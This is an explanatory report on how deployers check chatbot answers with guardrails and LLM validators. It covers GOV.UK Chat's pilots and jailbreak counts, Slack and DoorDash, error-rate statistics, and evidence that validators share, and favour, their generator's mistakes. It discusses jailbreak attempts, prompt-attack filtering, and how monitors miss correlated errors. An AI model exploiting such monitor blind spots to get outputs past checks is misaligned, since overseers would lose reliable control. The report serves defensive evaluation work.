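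By October 2025, GOV.UK Chat was using a single large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort incoming questions, write the answers and check them, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The only other model named in the record is Amazon's Titan, which helps the search compare texts by meaning. In one passage DSIT describes the validator as "another LLM", but this probably means another call to Claude Sonnet 4, since the developers' notes describe the check as another call to "the LLM". The team has designed the system so that it can change models, and the one in use today may be newer.

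The finished system checks text at several points. Code first checks the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it contains any. A model checks whether the user is trying to manipulate the system, and another step chooses the kind of reply based on whether the user sent a greeting, a request for advice or an ordinary question. After the generator writes an answer, the validator checks it for personal data, advice on illegal acts, political rhetoric and other unwanted content. The user sees the answer only if it passes. DSIT believes this last check will "very likely" catch any personal data that the earlier checks missed, but gives no measured detection rate.

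### What the pilots measured

The team ran two public pilots. In the first, on the web, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 users of a test version of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) put answer accuracy at 90%, up from 76% in the earliest test, and attributed the gain to the team's data scientists and better models. It also reported that the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the system, meaning to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response.

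The two results measure different things, which is why a system that stopped every attack still gave a faulty answer about one time in ten. To measure accuracy, subject experts and automated tools compared answers with official guidance and accepted only those that met all the standards of published content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. The blocking figure covers deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, and an attempt counted as stopped if it produced nothing inappropriate or harmful. An answer that leaves out a condition for claiming a benefit lowers the accuracy figure but doesn't affect the blocking figure.

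LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reported in May 2026 that Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, had asked the government chatbot whether a rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* explains that the scheme does have a limit, which applies when a person's expected adjusted net income is over £100,000. The chatbot's conclusion could therefore have been right for someone at exactly that figure, even though its reason was wrong.

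A validator that looks for personal data or political rhetoric wouldn't be expected to stop that reply. A groundedness check that had the right page should have caught the false reason. The team uses LLM judges to score groundedness, but DSIT describes this as part of evaluating the system, separate from the check each answer must pass before release. Some misleading answers would pass even a groundedness check. In *Government launches AI chatbot*, Which? asked the chatbot whether people start paying income tax when they earn £12,570 a year. It correctly replied that they don't, but failed to mention that they pay tax on anything they earn above that amount.

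The 508 blocked attempts are also weaker evidence about the output validator than they seem. The team doesn't explain in its summary how it counted attempts. If it relied mainly on the system's own detectors, a successful attack that no detector noticed would be missing from both the total and the failures. The team also doesn't separate the questions the system refused at the start from the answers the validator blocked at the end, so the validator may have stopped most of the attempts or hardly any. The first pilot apparently used OpenAI's models and the second used Claude, so the total combines results from at least two different validators. Even without these problems, a system with a small failure rate could still block all 508 attempts.

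In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2026), the minister answering for the department, made the narrower claim that the system had stopped every attempt in the October 2025 pilot. Lloyd added that the team had worked with Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute to put the guardrails in place. So Anthropic, which supplies the model, also helped to design the controls on it.

The team's reports on the pilots don't include the false-positive rate that it was worried about in 2024, but they show that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the team counted blocked answers as unanswered, the validator wrongly blocked answers to at most 12% of these questions. The true figure is probably well below that, because the chatbot also declines when it can't find the guidance or the question is unclear.

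GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. Users found this acceptable, but they were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Streaming also tested well, and the team is considering it, but expects it to take substantial work because some guardrails would need redesigning. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a continuing tension between safety and a natural conversation.

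The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026. By the official launch in May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports that performance matched the recent pilot. If all the questions were within scope and the pilot's rates held, the chatbot answered about 13,200 of them, and about 1,300 of those answers were wrong or incomplete in some way. The validator wasn't meant to catch most of these errors, so each answer comes with links to the official pages and a reminder to check them.

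### Slack and DoorDash

The Government Digital Service applies the rules it writes to everyone, but Slack, which sells workplace chat software, lets customers change some of its rules. Slack lists six protections for its AI features: thresholds to prevent false statements, safety instructions in the prompt, measures against prompt injection, filtering of web addresses, validation of the output's format, and content safety filters. An administrator can set the content filters to "Maximum", "Default" or "None". The default setting aims to block prompt attacks, hate speech, sexual content and similar material. "Maximum" also aims to block the profiling of employees, for instance by performance. "None" turns off the content filters but leaves the other five protections on.

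Slack says one reason to relax the filters is that they may block legitimate work, such as questions about company policy or searches for security information. The setting therefore lets each customer choose how many false alarms to accept, and a security firm may reasonably choose differently from a school. But Slack publishes no miss or false-alarm rates alongside the settings, so administrators have to learn each setting's effect from complaints or tests.

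Slack also handles blocked requests differently. A user who asks its assistant to name the least productive colleague will usually get an AI-written reply that declines and may suggest another question. This is friendlier than the retailer's fixed apology, but unlike that apology, a refusal written by a model could go wrong.

*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how DoorDash, an American delivery company, checks answers from the chatbot that supports its couriers. The company first tried a more sophisticated validator, but it was too slow and used too many tokens, so DoorDash replaced it with a cheaper two-layer check. Software first measures how closely the answer resembles passages in the company's help articles. If the resemblance is strong, the system treats the answer as unlikely to be invented. If it is weak, a model reads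 the answer along with the articles and the conversation so far, and checks that the answer is grounded, coherent and within company policy.

This saves money because most answers never reach the second model, but it limits what that model can catch. If the similarity check flags 80% of bad answers and the model catches 90% of the flagged ones, the two together catch only 72%. The similarity check could also miss an answer that copies the returns policy but changes thirty days to sixty, because the answer would still closely resemble the article. It could then reach the user without the model checking it. For rules where a single number matters, the retailer would need to send every answer to the model or have code compare the numbers.

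DoorDash found that generating an answer, checking it and possibly retrying took a long time. Relatively few answers were bad, so Jia and colleagues preferred to pass those cases to human agents. This was easier for DoorDash, which already had support staff, than it would be for a free public service with no one to take over.

For monitoring, the team could use a slower and more capable model because no courier was waiting for an answer. The team reviewed thousands of transcripts by hand to find common problems, then had this model or pattern-matching code look for them, while a human team kept checking random samples. DoorDash also ran a set of tests whenever someone changed a prompt, and blocked the change if any failed. In a later post, DoorDash called the 2024 system an "early solution" and discussed how hard it is to test a chatbot whose behaviour varies. With its old decision trees,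 engineers could change one step and trace the effect.

Jia and colleagues credit the guardrail with a 90% reduction in hallucinations (invented statements) and a 99% reduction in potentially severe compliance problems. These are the company's own figures. Jia and colleagues don't report the number of cases, how they were counted, or how many good answers the guardrail sent to human agents unnecessarily. A 90% reduction could leave one bad answer in a hundred or one in a thousand, depending on how many there were before.

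## How is the validator's own error rate measured?

Judging a validator requires four counts: the bad outputs it caught, the bad outputs it missed, the good outputs it blocked and the good outputs it let through. DoorDash did not publish these counts.

### The four counts

Suppose the retailer's chatbot drafts 100,000 answers and 1% of them are bad. The validator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

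| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 900 caught | 100 missed | 1,000 |
| Good answers | 1,980 false alarms | 97,020 correctly passed | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Of the 97,120 answers that customers receive, 100 are bad, so the residual rate is about 0.10%, roughly a tenth of the base rate. But only 900 of the 2,880 blocked answers (31%) are bad, so more than two thirds of the customers who see an apology should have seen an answer. Good drafts outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of 2% produces more than twice as many wrong blocks as right ones.

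A validator's precision, the share of its blocks that are right, depends heavily on the base rate of bad drafts. If a faulty update to the generator made 10% of drafts bad, 83% of the same validator's blocks would be right, but 1.1% of delivered answers would be bad. If a better generator cut the base rate to 0.1%, only 0.01% of delivered answers would be bad, but only 4% of blocks would be right. Staff who review blocked answers could easily mistake this improvement in the generator for a decline in the validator.

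Overall accuracy is even less useful, because this validator gives the right verdict on 97.9% of drafts, while one that approved every draft would be right on 99%.

### Choosing a threshold

When a validator returns a score, a stricter threshold catches more bad answers but also blocks more good ones. The table applies invented error rates for one validator at three thresholds to the same 100,000 drafts.

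| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad answers missed | Good answers blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 99.5% | 200 | 495 | 62% |
| Middle | 90% | 98% | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Strict | 95% | 95% | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle threshold catches 100 more bad answers but blocks 1,485 more good ones, or about 15 for each extra catch. Moving from middle to strict blocks about 59 more good answers for each extra catch. If a wrongly blocked answer takes £2 of staff time to put right, the last 50 catches cost nearly £120 each. That is a low price for stopping an answer that reveals a neighbour's address, but a high one for stopping an answer that is only clumsy. The retailer should therefore set a separate threshold for each rule where its software allows this. A validator that returns only "allow" or "block" has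 no threshold to adjust, but rewording its instructions can shift the balance similarly, though less predictably.

Safety classifiers differ widely in how they trade missed unsafe responses against false alarms. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 cases in English and Chinese. The responses came from four small models, two of which had been altered to suppress refusals, and 45% of the final responses were unsafe. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance, missing 10.60% of the unsafe responses and flagging 14.76% of the safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 produced far more false alarms than misses, while LlamaGuard-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard produced more misses than false alarms. Switching classifiers may therefore change the balance of errors even if the deployer leaves the threshold unchanged.

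On these responses, 83% of the flags from YuFeng-XGuard-8B were right. With the same error rates, only about 6% would be right if 1% of responses were unsafe. The figure for a shop's chatbot would probably be higher, because more than half of the test prompts were unsafe, and a safe reply to an alarming question is easier to mistake for a bad one than a safe reply to an ordinary question. In one case, OpenAI's classifier mistook a general overview of investment products for unqualified financial advice. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) found that checking users' inputs to models that handle images and text greatly increased refusals of harmless questions that looked risky. Specificity will be lower when measured on such questions than on ordinary traffic, and a deployer needs the figure for ordinary traffic to predict its workload.

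An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Wu and colleagues summarise each classifier with an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and reaches 100% only when both do. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 86.11% on final responses overall, but 35.16% on responses to one class of disguised request. A deployer should calculate error rates separately for each rule and each kind of input it cares about, although each rate will then be based on fewer examples.

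### Finding the misses

Blocked answers are easy to review because the system has already set them aside. Reviewers can count the false alarms among them, but the bad answers that the validator missed are all among those that customers received.

A validator much worse than the one in the first table can block nearly the same numbers of good and bad answers. If it catches only 10% of bad answers, but its generator gets 9% of drafts wrong, it also catches 900 bad answers. With 98% specificity, it blocks 1,820 good ones, compared with 1,980 for the first validator. Staff looking at the blocked answers would see little difference, but the first system delivers 100 bad answers and the second delivers 8,100, or about one in twelve of the answers its customers read.

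Complaints reveal some of the validator's misses, but not a representative sample. A customer wrongly told that she has sixty days to return a kettle has no reason to complain until the shop refuses it, and by then she may not mention the chatbot. The deployer therefore needs people to check a random sample of delivered answers.

When misses are rare, the sample has to be large. At a residual rate of 0.10%, a sample of 1,000 delivered answers would contain one bad answer on average, and about 36% of the time it would contain none. Suppose instead that reviewers read 5,000 delivered answers and find 5 bad ones, then read 300 blocked answers and find that 94 were rightly blocked. Scaled up to the full 100,000 drafts, these results give estimates of about 900 catches and 97 misses, for a sensitivity of around 90%. Because five is a small count, chance in that number alone means the sensitivity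 could be from about 80% to 97%. At a minute per answer, reading the delivered sample would take one person two working weeks.

Reviewers can save some of this effort by reading more of the answers whose scores fell just short of the threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated, and giving each of those answers less weight in the calculation. They still need to read some answers that the validator approved with high confidence, because those can be wrong too. Staff can also write bad answers, or edit existing answers to make them bad, and send them to the validator. This quickly produces hundreds of known bad cases, but measures sensitivity only to the kinds of mistake that staff thought of. The test of AWS's Automated Reasoning checks had the same limitation.

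### Correcting the flagged rate

A deployer may want to know its generator's error rate without reading thousands of new drafts each week. The share of drafts that the validator flags does not measure that rate. In the worked example, the validator flags 2.88% of drafts, nearly three times the true error rate.

If the deployer knows the validator's error rates, it can work backwards. Flags come from bad drafts the validator catches and good drafts it blocks by mistake:

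flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this equation, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for language models acting as judges, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

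For the retailer, the numerator is 0.0288 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.0088 and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.88, which gives 0.01, the true rate of 1%. If the flagged rate rose to 3.76% the following week and the validator's error rates stayed the same, the corrected rate would be 2%, so a rise of less than one percentage point in flags would mean that the generator's error rate had doubled.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate, and at low base rates it is extremely sensitive to specificity. The same flagged rate would imply that 0.43% of drafts were bad if the true specificity were 97.5%, and 1.56% if it were 98.5%. At 97% the result would be negative, because the validator would have flagged fewer drafts than its false alarms alone should produce.

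Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to put an interval around the corrected rate. (They estimate the share of correct answers, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here, and the reverse.) Without their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*g* + *r*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*b*] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

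Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* drafts, *r* is the corrected rate, *se* is the sensitivity measured on *b* drafts labelled bad, and *sp* is the specificity measured on *g* drafts labelled good. The three terms in the numerator represent uncertainty about the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

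With 100 good and 100 bad labelled drafts, the retailer's interval would extend 3.1 points each way, so the base rate could be anything from zero to about 4%. With 5,000 good and 300 bad, it would extend about 0.45 points each way. More than nine tenths of the remaining variance would come from the specificity term, so running the validator on more drafts would hardly help. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then using it to decide how to divide the rest of the budget. Under their approximate rule, the retailer would label about fifteen good drafts for every bad one.

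In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated as if the judge's raw verdicts were correct almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

The correction needs human labels anyway, so a deployer could instead have people evaluate the outputs directly. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of a fixed labelling budget on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two replies. For all seven judge models, using the labels for a simple human evaluation gave a more precise result than using them to correct the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges for which the correction came closest to matching the precision of human evaluation. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the correction was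 worthwhile even with the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

The retailer's case also favours relying on human labels, because the correction helps most when about half the answers are bad. With the same 5,300 labels, reviewing random drafts and ignoring the validator would give an interval of about ±0.27 points, compared with ±0.45 for the correction. Labelling 300 blocked and 5,000 delivered answers, then weighting the results by each group's share of drafts, would narrow the interval to about ±0.17 points and also measure the residual rate. The correction is probably best used to track the base rate between such audits.

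Small sets of labels have caused problems in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to identify recommendations of items missing from a shop or film catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels for its classifier, which decided whether comments from two reviewers were similar and correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis calculated its intervals by resampling both the papers and these error rates 10,000 times. It set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. Three errors in 94 would not be unusual for a validator whose true specificity is 98%. If the retailer's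 validator got that result and the retailer followed the same practice, it would report a base rate of zero while its chatbot was drafting 1,000 bad answers.

### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the base rate changes, provided the validator's error rates stay the same. A deployer could then measure the validator once and reuse the figures. But a validator may detect one generator's mistakes much more easily than another's, so its error rates could change when the generator changes.

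*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the shortcut of applying one set of judge error rates to two models, using exam questions answered by the older models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. But the judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, where random guessing gives 1, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's answers. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, and the entire 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, wrongly ranked Gemma below Qwen.

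This happens because the correction divides by a number close to zero when sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide. No formula could get much information from a judge this weak, but a different method, PPI++, did correctly put Gemma ahead. It averages the human labels and adjusts the result using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when they are uninformative. It estimated a lead of about 15 points, three times the real gap.

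Biology was the worse of the two subjects that Fiedler examined in detail, and the retailer's validator, with a sum of 1.88, is much stronger. Even so, a deployer that changes its generator should label some of the new model's outputs before trusting the old error rates. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, the number of labelled examples, and whether those examples came from the model under evaluation.

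In their test of 18 safety classifiers, Wu and colleagues also found that some classifiers' scores differed depending on which model wrote the responses. NVIDIA's classifier had an F1 score of 78.98% on final responses from Qwen3 models and 83.98% on those from Gemma 4 models. The larger ShieldGemma scored 62.02% and 51.19%, so it did worse on responses from Gemma, the model family Google built it on. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's two scores were within two points of each other. Some of these gaps may reflect different shares of unsafe responses, which affect F1 even when a classifier's error rates are constant.

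Other text in the validator's prompt can also change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by having each judge the same responses twice, once with the user's question alone and once with harmless Wikipedia passages added to the question. The 54,179 responses came from eight generator models answering harmful questions. Since the passages didn't change what the response said, a reliable safety check should have given the same verdict both times. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped, and the rate ranged from 5% to 15% across the five models.

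A flip can correct a mistake as well as cause one. She and colleagues labelled 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. If that sample is representative, the passages changed about 5.4% of all verdicts from right to wrong and about 3.0% from wrong to right. The net loss of 2.4 points is modest, but a deployer that compared only the overall accuracy of the two versions would not see how many verdicts had changed.

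A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. For GPT-oss-20B, the least stable of the five models on outputs, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The generator also affected the flip rate, but its effect differed between models. Responses from Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in two of the Llama Guard models and the most in GPT-oss-20B. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced the flip rate for all five, and letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer cut its rate by about 1.5 points, but neither came close to eliminating the flips.

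These were safety checks, for which the passages were a distraction. A groundedness check needs the passages, so the retailer should measure each validator with the exact prompt it will use in production, including the usual number of retrieved passages.

### What no failures means

If a test finds no failures in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons whose operation has gone well every time so far.

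The number 3 comes from finding the highest failure rate at which a clean record is still plausible. If each case fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* reports 508 failed attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat during its pilots. This rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate of such attempts at 3/508, or about 0.6%, so the system could still be tricked once in every 170 attempts. For a public service with many users, that could mean regular failures.

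Even this limit assumes that the cases are independent, have only two possible outcomes and share a constant probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. The attempts may not be independent, because people who try to trick a chatbot tend to repeat themselves with small variations. If the 508 attempts amounted to 50 distinct ones, the limit would be nearer 6%. The probability of failure probably also changed when the team replaced the underlying model between pilots.

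The rule also assumes that someone noticed every attempt and every failure. If five successful attacks were missing from the record, the real failure rate would be about 1%, which is above the rule's upper limit. A planned test avoids this problem because the testers know in advance which cases are bad.

The rule also helps in deciding how large a test should be. To show with 95% confidence that a validator misses fewer than 1% of a certain kind of bad output, the retailer needs about 300 independent examples of that kind with no misses, or about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. The limit is deliberately pessimistic and isn't an estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when several limits are combined, so a deployer shouldn't multiply the limits for two checks and present the result as another 95% limit.

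### The human labels

Every calculation so far depends on the assumption that people know which outputs are bad. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their method, which treats human judgement as the truth and requires reviewers either to agree or to have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements.

When bad outputs are rare, two reviewers can agree on nearly all outputs while often disagreeing about which ones are bad. Suppose they each read the same 1,000 answers and mark 20 as bad, but only 10 answers are marked by both. They agree on 980 of the 1,000 answers, or 98%, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them marked as bad. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. A deployer should report kappa or a similar measure, or the overlap in answers marked as bad, alongside the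 raw percentage.

Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate most in the sample of delivered answers. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of good answers as bad, a sample of 5,000 will contain about 50 false misses and only about 5 real ones. The validator's sensitivity would then seem to be below 50% when it is really 90%. A second person should check every apparent miss before anyone counts it, and should also reread some of the answers the first reviewer passed to look for bad ones that reviewer overlooked.

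The labels need to come from people who haven't seen the validator's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it. Any such pull makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Hiding the verdict is a simple fix, but reviewers can still guess it if they know they are labelling only blocked answers, so it is better to mix blocked and delivered answers.

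Using other models as labellers is cheaper but raises a similar problem. Wu and colleagues took the majority verdict of three large models as the correct label and sent a case to people only when none of the models in the majority could support its verdict with an exact quotation from the text. The published error rates therefore mostly measure disagreement with those three models, and a classifier is scored as correct when it makes the same mistakes they do.

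The standard can also shift while people are applying it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that asks people to grade some of a model's outputs and then selects the automatic checks that best match their grades. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar calls criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

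A reviewer at the retailer might initially approve the sentence "We'll do our best to sort out your refund", then start marking it as a promise that breaks rule 4 after reading several conversations in which customers took it as a commitment. Neither decision is careless, but the same sentence now has two different labels, and part of the validator's apparent error rate comes from the change in how she interprets the rule.

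The retailer can allow for this by having reviewers grade a first batch just to settle the rules. The reviewers then write down their decisions on borderline cases, give the rules a version number and regrade the batch. The retailer can use that batch to improve the validator's instructions, but it should measure error rates on fresh answers, because instructions adjusted to fit one set of labels will look better on that set than on others. If the rules change again in September, a comparison with May's error rates is fair only if someone regrades the May answers under the new rules and reruns the old validator on them with its May instructions.

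## Can a model from the same vendor be an independent check?

A model from the same vendor as the generator can catch many bad answers, but the two models will probably make some of the same mistakes. Most studies find that another vendor's model shares fewer of the generator's mistakes, though the difference ranges from large to almost nothing.

### The conditional miss rate

The key measure is the conditional miss rate, which is the share of this generator's wrong outputs that the validator passes. The retailer's validator is fully independent only if its miss rate is no higher on the chatbot's errors than on equally difficult errors from other sources.

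Correlated errors also reduce the value of adding another check. Suppose the chatbot drafts 1,000 bad answers, and the retailer has two validators that each miss 10% of them. If their errors are independent, the second validator misses 10 of the 100 bad answers that the first missed, so 1% of the bad answers reach customers. If their errors are correlated, the second might miss 60 of those 100, and 6% would reach customers. It would still miss 10% overall if it missed only 40 of the 900 that the first caught. The retailer therefore can't tell from the separate miss rates how many bad answers will get past both validators.

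A test on planted errors, such as a return period that staff changed from thirty days to sixty, can also understate how often the validator misses real ones. The chatbot makes its own errors because its model gave the wrong answer a high probability, and a validator with similar training may do the same. Suppose 70% of the chatbot's errors are simple slips, and the validator misses 5% of them. The other 30% are misreadings of the policy that the validator tends to share, and it misses 60% of those. The conditional miss rate is then 21.5%, but a test made up of planted slips would give 5%.

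*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models what happens when a system repeats such a check. Some errors are more likely than others to pass the validator, and the errors that survive one check are mostly those with a high chance of surviving the next. In Han's example, half of the generator's answers are wrong, each check catches 70% of the errors on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same error is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the delivered answers would be wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% predicted by assuming the checks are independent. If the validator can never detect 5% of the errors, repeating the check will never remove them. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, and the size of the effect in a real product depends on how strongly real models' errors correlate.

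### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions, including 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

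These figures affect the miss rate of a validator that works out its own answer and compares it with the draft, though they aren't miss rates themselves. Such a validator passes a wrong draft only if it makes the same mistake. If it also fails half of the questions the generator failed, and 60% of its wrong answers match the generator's, it passes 30% of the wrong drafts. If only a third matched, it would pass 17%.

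Sharing a vendor made a fairly small difference. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicted 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 62% for two from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar errors, regardless of who built them. A model from another company may still make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

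It may therefore be more useful to measure similarity directly than to infer it from the vendor's name. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a score for this called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and higher scores mean they make more of the same mistakes.

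Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the analysis allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish the cause of this correlation. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from a conversation about a kettle.

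*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to a groundedness check. Nine models from seven vendors read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

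Two models' errors were only slightly less correlated when the models came from different vendors, with an average correlation of about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same vendor. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different vendors, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the same-vendor average comes from only two pairs. People also disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

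*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to validate labels for online shopping data, reports a much wider gap, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The within-family pairs probably include the same model with different prompts, which would explain part of the difference from Kohli's result.

Suppose these correlations held for two of the retailer's validators, each of which misses 10% of bad answers. When one validator missed a bad answer, the probability that the other also missed it would be 0.10 + 0.90 × the correlation. With the figures from *SynthAVE*, that is 58% within a family and 41% across families. With Kohli's, it is 49% and 45%. The 60% in the earlier example is therefore plausible for two models from the same vendor, and even the lowest of these figures is about four times the 10% expected if the validators were independent.

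### Do models pass their own mistakes?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how a validator treats its own generator's errors, which the correlations between judges don't directly show. They had 37 models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families, on nine sets of problems from Sudoku to social science. Checking solutions from other families improved the results most, and self-checking improved them least. The more closely the solutions resembled the checker's own, the more wrong ones it accepted.

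Part of the advantage of outside checkers may come from how the study measured improvement. A strong model makes few errors, and those tend to be on hard questions, so it has little to catch when it checks its own answers. It has more errors to find in weaker models' answers, and many are easier to catch.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Verification Mirage* by having six models each judge the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, to questions about medical images. Each judge saw the answers in a fresh context without knowing which model had written them, and the analysis allowed for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing each model's errors were. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a validator that passes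 10% of another model's wrong answers would pass between 20% and 49% of its own.

This is the most direct evidence that using the same model for both jobs raises the conditional miss rate. In the main test, models checking only their own answers accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones. The retailer's figure would probably be lower, because the models were small open-weight ones and, in a comparison of five of them, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. Jin and colleagues also tested only identical models, so their result doesn't show how much a different model from the same vendor would help.

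### Self-preference

A model that judges other models' work may also favour text it wrote, which researchers call self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge model ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so a deployer can't prevent it by leaving the generator's name out of the validator's prompt.

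Other work casts doubt on how general the effect is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own output in data from earlier experiments on whether models favour AI-written text. It also describes a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. One possible explanation is that judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

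A preference for related models has more support. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used judges from four open-weight families and never let a judge score its own output. Judges still favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points after the analysis allowed for differences between the families being judged. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found a preference within the family in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models.

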